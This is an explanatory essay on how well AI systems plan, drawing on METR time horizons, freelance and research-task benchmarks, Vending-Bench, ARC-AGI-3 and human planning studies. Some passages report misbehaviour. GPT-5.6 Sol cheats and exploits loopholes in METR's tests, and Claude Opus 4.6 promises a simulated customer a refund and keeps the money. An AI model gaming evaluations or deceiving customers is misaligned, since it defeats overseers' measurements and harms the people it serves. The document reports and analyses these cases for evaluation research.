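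In METR's data, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So for many tasks, success depended more on what the task required than on luck. On the tasks it always failed, GPT-5 may have lacked a planning ability, but it could equally have lacked knowledge of a particular tool.

### Past the end of the scale

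METR's estimates became less certain as models improved. Only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra (2026) adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements. She works at METR and doesn't take its 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

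The estimated horizons also depend on choices in the analysis. In March 2026 METR (2026) fixed a modeling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation. On METR's current fit, horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023.

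Cheating caused a larger problem in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model broke the rules or used loopholes more often than any public model METR had tested on its standard scaffold. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. R&D World reports that when METR left out the cheating attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three figures robust. A loophole can let a model pass a long task without planning the work the task was meant to require.

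*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest update, came out on November 20 and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40.

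### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that clients had paid professionals to do. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built it from 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken the professional about 11 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its result is at least as good as the professional's.

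When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The brief describes what the client wants but not how to produce it, and nobody checks the intermediate steps. To succeed, the agent therefore has to come up with a workable plan for each project, and the projects cover a wider range of work than software.

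The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% doesn't measure how much planning improved, because better tools or more skill at drawing would raise the score even if the plans stayed the same. Many of the failures in 2025 involved poor-quality work, missing parts or unusable files. An agent can plan an animation well and still fail because it can't render the video.

### Research tasks inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete real research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

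These figures give another check on Ord's model. With a constant hazard, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would imply about 21% on the longer ones. The actual rate was 35%. In March it was 13%, compared with a prediction of 5%. Both times, success fell more slowly with length than a constant hazard would predict. Researchers may hand over a long task only when they expect the agent to manage it, which would make the longer tasks look easier than they are.

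The type of work made a large difference. The next table combines the report's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article about the report.

| Type of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
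| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

An agent that monitors a training run mostly compares new readings with what it expects, while an agent that writes code for serving models has to fit that code into a large existing system. Writing the serving code probably takes more planning, but it also takes more knowledge of the system, and the success rates can't separate the effects of planning and knowledge. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, so part of the trend may reflect their choices.

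People did much of the planning before these tasks began. A researcher chose the question and picked out a part of the work that would take a few hours. In its first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

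OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one specialist in pretraining (the first, longest stage of training) said an agent had suggested important ones. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the agents' remaining weaknesses include experiment planning, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

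Other companies report a similar division of labor. In October 2026 Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Steering could mean anything from correcting one detail to redesigning the change, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the planning people did. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

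#### Why the companies' horizons are shorter

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used the companies' figures to calculate 80% horizons for their everyday work. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for impossible tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

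Naam concludes that charts of time horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real work. Part of the gap arises because METR times contractors who are new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. The same job might count as three hours on METR's scale and 20 minutes on a company's. Accounting for this still leaves a gap of three or four times, probably because real work has messier goals and results that are harder to check. Naam's comparison also relies on extrapolated horizons for the newest models, so the exact multiples are less reliable than the overall finding that the charts overstate ability.

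### Translating Bun into Rust

Some of the longest successful runs had a finished example to follow, such as an existing program to translate. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes translating Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days.

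The old program defined the goal in complete detail, because every Zig function showed what its replacement had to do. Its files and functions were also an obvious way to divide the work. Bun's tests are largely JavaScript and TypeScript programs that Bun itself runs, so they could check the new version as well as the old one. The Rust compiler checked each piece before any test ran.

Some planning remained. Zig programmers release memory themselves, whereas the Rust compiler normally requires the code to show which part of the program owns each piece of data. An ownership decision in one file affects every other file that uses the same data, so the subgoals could interfere with each other. An engineer who settled the ownership rules at the start would have done much of this planning for the model.

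The port is strong evidence that a loop can do a very large amount of work when it has a precise goal and frequent checks, but much weaker evidence that the same loop could have designed Bun. The port reused the original developers' decisions about what the program should do and how its parts should fit together.

### A search by 950 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists adapted to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did.

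The agents worked for nearly 20,000 hours in total, but the search isn't a 20,000-hour task in METR's sense, because different agents can search different parts of a database without knowing what the others have found. METR gives searching a huge haystack for needles as an example of work that isn't really long, since many people or model calls could do it in parallel. The plan could be as short as "search each section for systems with these features, then compare the best candidates".

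The hard part is knowing which features to look for and which candidates deserve attention. If the agents worked that out themselves, they did the most important planning, but if a biologist told them, they skillfully carried out a large search that the biologist had planned.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed Anthropic's account. He told CNN in October 2026 that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than the company had suggested. Anthropic had told *The New York Times* in September that Claude was not trained on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them.

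Anthropic's reply concerns how the Copenhagen work might have reached the agents, but it doesn't settle how much direction the company's own biologists gave. To judge that, outsiders would need the original instructions and a record of when people stepped in. The search shows that many agents can cover a lot of material quickly, but without those records its value as evidence of planning is uncertain.

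### Running a vending machine

A long task can also consist of easy decisions that a model has to keep making sensibly. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, tests this by having a model run a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and collects the cash. Its score is the money it has at the end plus the value of its unsold goods.

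No single decision is difficult, and the model can check its stock and bank balance at any time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who tried once. But in its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing and finished with $476, less than it started with.

In one failed run, Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived before it had. It tried to stock the machine, got errors, and eventually decided to close the business, which the simulation didn't allow. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime. The plan to order goods and then stock them was sound. The failure began with the false assumption about the delivery, which Sonnet could have corrected by checking the inventory, and each later decision built on that assumption.

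Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the record outgrew the model's memory, so running out of memory was probably not the main cause. Runs by the same model also varied widely, so a model with a good average could still occasionally collapse.

Andon Labs released a harder version, Vending-Bench 2, in November 2025. It lasts a simulated year and adds suppliers who overcharge, late deliveries, and customers who want refunds. Models again start with $500, and the score is the final bank balance. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,478 that month, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,018 in February 2026. Companies have released much stronger models since then.

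Even the February result was far below the $63,000 a year that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn. A model that stays in business for the whole year has avoided the early breakdowns, so this gap suggests weaknesses in strategy, such as choosing products or bargaining with suppliers. A model can also raise its score through conduct that an owner wouldn't want. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then kept the money.

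### Why success does not isolate planning

A person's time on a task includes work that a model may not need to do. METR notes that agents look up fewer things and often write code in one attempt where a person would work through several versions. If a programmer spends eight hours of a 12-hour task learning an unfamiliar library, a model that already knows the library has a much shorter task, and its success reflects knowledge as well as planning.

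Chen and colleagues write that a better scaffold also lets the same model complete measurably longer tasks, and they list measuring the model's own contribution among the field's main open measurement problems. A longer time horizon therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model plans better.

Feedback explains some of the difference in how well models do on different kinds of work. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's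 standard for employees.

Those results could mean that models plan badly when a goal is vague, that developers have trained them mainly on tasks with checkable answers, or that a loop can't fix undetected mistakes. Scoring an argument takes hardly any planning, so poor judgment alone must explain some of the shortfall.

Even if success depended only on planning and execution, a success rate couldn't show which one was the weakness. Suppose one system writes a sound plan 95% of the time and carries out a sound plan correctly 50% of the time, and another system has these two rates reversed. Both succeed on 47.5% of tasks, but the first needs better execution and the second needs better plans.

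A more direct test would run the same model on the same tasks twice, once with its own plan and once with an expert's, with the same scaffold, tools and time limit. The hints in the LongCoT-mini experiment came close to this, but the published success rates from METR, the Remote Labor Index and OpenAI don't include such a comparison. The test wouldn't fully isolate planning, because an expert's plan usually contains knowledge as well as an order of steps. For example, "Check the cache before changing the database" gives the model a first step and also a clue that the cache might be the problem.

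## Where machine planning exceeds human planning and where it falls short

Comparing a model's plan with an expert's makes sense only if people plan well, and human planning has limits. Machines plan better than people in some respects and worse in others, depending partly on whether the machine is a search program or a language model.

| Respect | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Depth | How many actions ahead the planner looks before choosing one |
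| Breadth | How many alternatives it compares |
| Length | How many correct actions it can put together in one plan |
| Speed | How long it takes to find a plan |
| Quality | How close the plan is to the shortest or cheapest one |
| Unfamiliar tasks | How well it does on a first attempt without instructions |
| Giving up | How often it recognizes a hopeless goal, and how often it abandons a reachable one |

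### How far ahead people look

Researchers cannot directly observe how far ahead a person plans, so they estimate it by writing a program that imitates the player, varying how deeply it searches, and finding the depth at which its moves best match the player's. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to a version of four-in-a-row.

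Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to line up four wins. The board allows about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, which used the same game to study people with brain damage. The first player can choose from 36 squares and the second from 35, so there are 1,260 possible sequences of two moves and more than 45 million of five. A player who looks far ahead therefore has to ignore most of the options.

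van Opheusden and colleagues found that players searched more deeply as they gained expertise, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games played on phones. Players also searched more deeply when they had more time per move. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, relate this to an old dispute over whether experts owe their skill to looking ahead or to recognizing patterns. The result supports looking ahead, but the skilled players also remembered board positions more accurately, so pattern recognition probably contributed too.

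Beginners search much less. Collins, Zhang and colleagues studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, almost all of them new to the players, in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026). A program that looked one move ahead generally matched how people played a game for the first time. It checked only whether a move advanced the player's own line or blocked the opponent's.

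In another of their experiments, 238 people judged how fair each game was before playing it. The program that best matched their answers simulated about six complete games, using the one-move rule for both players, and counted the results. It explained 81% of the variation between games in people's judgments. A program that planned further ahead, searching about five moves deep, matched people less well and explained only 65%.

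The deeper program examined about 500 times as many positions. People plan shallowly in a new game, but even with little thought, their judgments followed the correct answers fairly well in the 78 games for which Collins and colleagues could calculate them.

People aren't always limited to looking one move ahead, either. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes gem-collecting puzzles that require looking one to eight steps ahead. At each level of difficulty, people's initial plans most often matched those of the planner that looked only as far ahead as the puzzle required.

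### Good plans that begin badly

People also reject some good plans too early. Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, had people plan short sequences of moves in which each move won or lost a known amount. People tended to stop evaluating a sequence when they reached a large loss, even when later moves would have more than made up for it.

Suppose one route loses 70 points and then gains 140, while another gains 20 and then loses 20. The first route ends 70 points ahead and the second breaks even. Someone who stops planning at the 70-point loss never counts the 140-point gain and takes the second route.

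This habit saves effort, and it does little harm when big losses seldom lead anywhere good. But Huys and colleagues found that people kept doing it even when it made their results much worse, and that an ordinary dislike of losing didn't fully explain it. A programmer can avoid this problem by having a search program discard a branch only after establishing that it can't beat the best one found so far.

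### Search programs

Search programs have long planned better than people in games and puzzles with exact rules. IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine up to 200 million chess positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The best chess programs are now far stronger than any person. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solves a small Blocksworld problem faster than a person can read it.

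Search programs can plan further ahead than people, compare more alternatives and work faster, and some can also prove that a plan is the shortest possible. But they can't start on a task like "organize a conference" until a person or a language model has described it in a formal language.

### People and language models on the same problems

Valmeekam and colleagues collected a human baseline for Blocksworld. They explained the rules to 50 people, took them through an example, and asked each to write a plan for one problem. Thirty-nine people (78%) wrote a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, although the researchers had not asked for short plans.

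GPT-4 solved 35% of PlanBench's 600 problems, well below this human baseline, but by September 2024 o1-preview had solved 97.8%, well above it. With only 50 people tested, the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 87%, but o1-preview's score is above that range. The people were beginners who each attempted one problem, and a bit of practice would probably have raised their score. The comparison also covers only problems with a handful of blocks and plain names.

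No human baseline exists for much longer plans. Some of the valid plans that Corrêa and colleagues collected from language models ran to more than 200 actions, and their largest Blocksworld problem had 477 blocks. A person could solve that problem in at most 1,908 actions, four per block, by first putting every block on the table. At five seconds per action, writing 1,908 actions would take more than two and a half hours, and a single slip could make the plan invalid. Few people would manage this without notes or a computer. The models have an advantage here because they can write longer plans without an error, not because they look further ahead.

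On longer practical work, people held up better than the models did in METR's early data.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a player copes with something unfamiliar. It consists of 135 small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released in March 2026. The player gets a list of available actions but no rules and no goal, and has to work out both by trying things.

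ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public played the games at a test center in San Francisco. ARC Prize paid them about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they beat, and gave them one attempt at each game. Each game was beaten by at least two people, which is what ARC Prize means when it says that humans can solve 100% of them. But on the 25 public games, only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried the easiest game beat it, while two of the 14 who tried one of the hardest did.

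#### How the scoring works

ARC Prize scores a model on how few actions it uses compared with a person. If the human standard for a level is *h* actions and the model finishes the level in *a* actions, the score for that level is

(*h* / *a*)²,

up to a cap of 115%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the standard gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the standard comes from the middle of the ranking of people who completed the level. It therefore represents a typical successful player, and leaves out everyone who got stuck.

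When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.37% for a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4 and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize planned to stop a model after it took five times as many actions as humans used. A model that finished every level just inside that limit would score 4%, so these scores mean the models failed to finish most levels.

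#### From below 1% to the human standard

Models closed the gap within eight months. The table gives scores in ARC Prize's usual setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it selects. It also gives scores with a provider adapter, a scaffold that keeps the model's hidden reasoning between calls and condenses the record when it gets long.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Usual setup | Provider adapter |
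|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | March | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the November scores in the usual setup. The ARC Prize leaderboard also lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2, presumably with an adapter. Smaller models are still far behind, with Claude Haiku 5.5 scoring 2.82% in October and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scoring 5.81%.

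According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. In effect, it turned unfamiliar games into formal planning problems, which models were already good at solving.

More thinking per move also made the runs cheaper, because the model needed fewer moves and therefore fewer calls. In the usual setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort. Even $26,000 is expensive compared with a tester's fee.

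#### What the early failures were

A low score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't necessarily mean bad planning, because a player has to discover the rules and the goal before it can plan. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* summarizes ARC Prize's examination of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one game, Opus noticed by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined these findings to work out that it had to line up the container and then pour to copy a target picture. In another game, GPT-5.5 guessed that it might be playing Breakout, an old arcade game, and wasted its moves on that theory.

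The format of the games probably mattered as well. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, with short strings of characters in place of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat every level without being told the rules, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the model. The comparison is inexact because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial and can't be fully reproduced in text, and because the two tests used different scaffolds. Even so, a model that could discover the rules and plan in the text games had scored almost nothing on the originals.

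It is unclear how far the later gains extend to other unfamiliar tasks. Developers trained the newer models after ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the models could have practiced on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Witness is one person's benchmark and the report concerns a July model, so these results are a reason for caution more than a measure of current ability.

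### Finding a viewpoint in a room

*Planning with the Views* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested planning in three-dimensional space. A model saw a picture of a real room, an overhead view of it, and a second picture taken from somewhere else in the room. It could move a virtual camera by half a meter or rotate it by 30 degrees, then see the result. Within ten turns, it had to state the position and direction from which the second picture was taken, to within half a meter and 30 degrees.

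Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 13 models, with 21.3%. GPT-5.4 Pro got 19.9%, and most of the others stayed below 10%. The shortest path between the two viewpoints averaged only about four camera actions.

The models did better when they didn't have to find the path. Given a sequence of camera moves and four pictures, the best model picked the resulting view 53% of the time, and about 71% of the time when the distance was short. In at least nine in ten successes at the main task by the five models that Wang and colleagues examined, the model moved the camera until the target came into view. The models very rarely worked out the location from the other views without going there.

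Extra turns helped up to a point. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate rose from 10.8% with ten turns to 17.7% with 20, but only to 19.6% with 30. Training helped much more. Wang and colleagues let a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, explore rooms and recorded how its viewpoints connected. They then trained it on paths from this record, including paths from failed attempts. Its success rate rose from 2.5% to 47.8%, more than twice that of the best large model, although it too mostly succeeded by approaching the target until it could see it.

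The main comparison was with random guessing, so the 21.3% doesn't measure how far the models were behind a person. It also describes models from spring 2026. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) gives some idea of what has changed since, although it covers robot control and doesn't repeat the viewpoint test. On real robots, GPT-6 Astra deliberately moved the camera to get a view it needed for its next action. In simulators, it often noticed failed actions and tried again. On one set of precise two-handed tasks, allowing it ten times the usual number of steps roughly tripled its success rate, to 81.9%.

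GPT-6 Astra still had trouble with long household tasks. It lost track of its progress across many subtasks and of side effects of its own actions, such as a refrigerator it had left open. It couldn't reliably recover from irreversible mistakes, and on a real robot, safety constraints, mechanical limits and the need to act in real time kept it from simply retrying.

#### One model on four tests

Gemini 3.1 Pro took four of these tests, and its results show how much depends on the form in which a problem arrives.

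| Test | What the model received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 360 formal planning problems | Every fact, action and goal, in text | Solved 245, more than any of three classical planners |
| Five imitations of ARC-AGI-3 games | No rules, states as short text | Beat every level |
| ARC-AGI-3 | No rules, states as grids | 0.37% |
| Finding a viewpoint | Pictures of a room | 21.3% |

The scores measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. But the model planned well whenever it received the state as text, even if it had to discover the rules itself, and it planned badly when it had to work out a spatial layout on its own. A self-prompting loop on a computer mostly deals with text, so it is more like the tasks in the first two rows than those in the last two.

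### When to give up

A planner can give up too early or too late. People in an experiment by Huys and colleagues dropped sequences worth finishing. Collins and colleagues found that people can judge quite well whether a new game will be fair before making a move, which helps them decide whether it is worth their time.

Language models used to be poor at recognizing impossible goals. In the tests described earlier, o1-preview identified only 27% of impossible Blocksworld problems. Those tests had no human baseline, and ARC Prize's counts can't be used as one. People failed to beat the game in 197 of the 342 attempts on its public games, but the counts don't separate those who gave up from those who ran out of time. All of the games also had solutions, so players never had to recognize an impossible one. It is therefore unclear whether current models or people are better at recognizing when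 to give up.

### Forecasting

To choose between plans, a planner has to estimate how each would turn out. AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people do. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead had been 20 points in spring 2025. AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time one had won.

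A forecaster and a planner need different probabilities. Suppose a company is equally likely to launch a product in March or June, with a 50% chance of success in March and an 80% chance in June. The right forecast is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 80% = 65%. That number is accurate, but it doesn't show that June is the better choice. To plan the launch, the company needs the two separate figures, and somebody has to think of waiting until June.

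Contest questions are also already written, with a date and a rule for deciding the answer. In a self-prompting loop, the model has to come up with both the options and the questions about them. The Metaculus results are good evidence that models are no longer at much of a disadvantage to people in forecasting, but they are little evidence of whether a model can think of a good plan.

### The planning overhang

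Some writers on AI risk have argued that models could become much better at planning than at acting, and that this would be dangerous. Earlier discussions mostly pictured weak agents that pursued goals badly and gradually improved. Language models instead became good at planning and forecasting without pursuing goals of their own. Once somebody builds a capable agent, it can use those models to plan and become effective almost immediately. The term for this, "planning overhang", is modeled on "hardware overhang", which means spare computing power that a new program could suddenly use.

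People could take this as a reason to restrict agents and use models only as tools. They could also take it as a reason to develop agents sooner, before the overhang grows, if they assume somebody will build them anyway.

The argument was weak when GPT-4 was the leading model, because GPT-4 couldn't reliably plan for five blocks. It fits Gemini 3.1 Pro better, since that model outscored classical planners but failed almost completely at ARC-AGI-3 in the same period. It also fits GPT-6 Astra, whose score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a different scaffold, because the model already had an ability that the usual setup hadn't brought out.

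In other cases, models act better than they plan. GPT-4o could usually choose a sensible next action but seldom wrote a sound plan for a whole task. OpenAI's agents complete many research tasks without help, but planning experiments is still one of their weaknesses. Developers also now train models to work in loops, so planning and acting have improved together. The sudden combination that the argument depends on therefore looks less likely than it did a few years ago.

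### What people know without writing it down

A contrary argument is that a loop plans with less knowledge than a person does. Much of what a person believes and wants is stored in the connections between brain cells, and the person may never have put it into words. A loop can consult only what has been written down. One reply is that human thought may itself work on something like sentences, which would make the difference smaller than it seems. A scaffold could also attach probabilities to the beliefs in its record to capture some of what plain statements leave out.

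The argument leaves out what a model learned in training, which is also stored in connections and goes far beyond the prompt. It is more convincing about knowledge a planner picks up on the job. An engineer who has worked on a program for years knows which parts tend to break and which colleague to ask, and has probably written down little of it. Naam observes that an expert can be up to ten times faster than a newcomer to the same project, which suggests how valuable such knowledge is.

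The two ARC-AGI-3 setups show a similar loss within a single task. GPT-6 Astra did much worse when it could keep only the notes it had chosen to write than when the scaffold preserved its reasoning, so the notes must have left out things it later needed. A fuller record can prevent some of this loss. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 paper contest with a scaffold that stores everything the model has seen and done and lets the model search that history with code.
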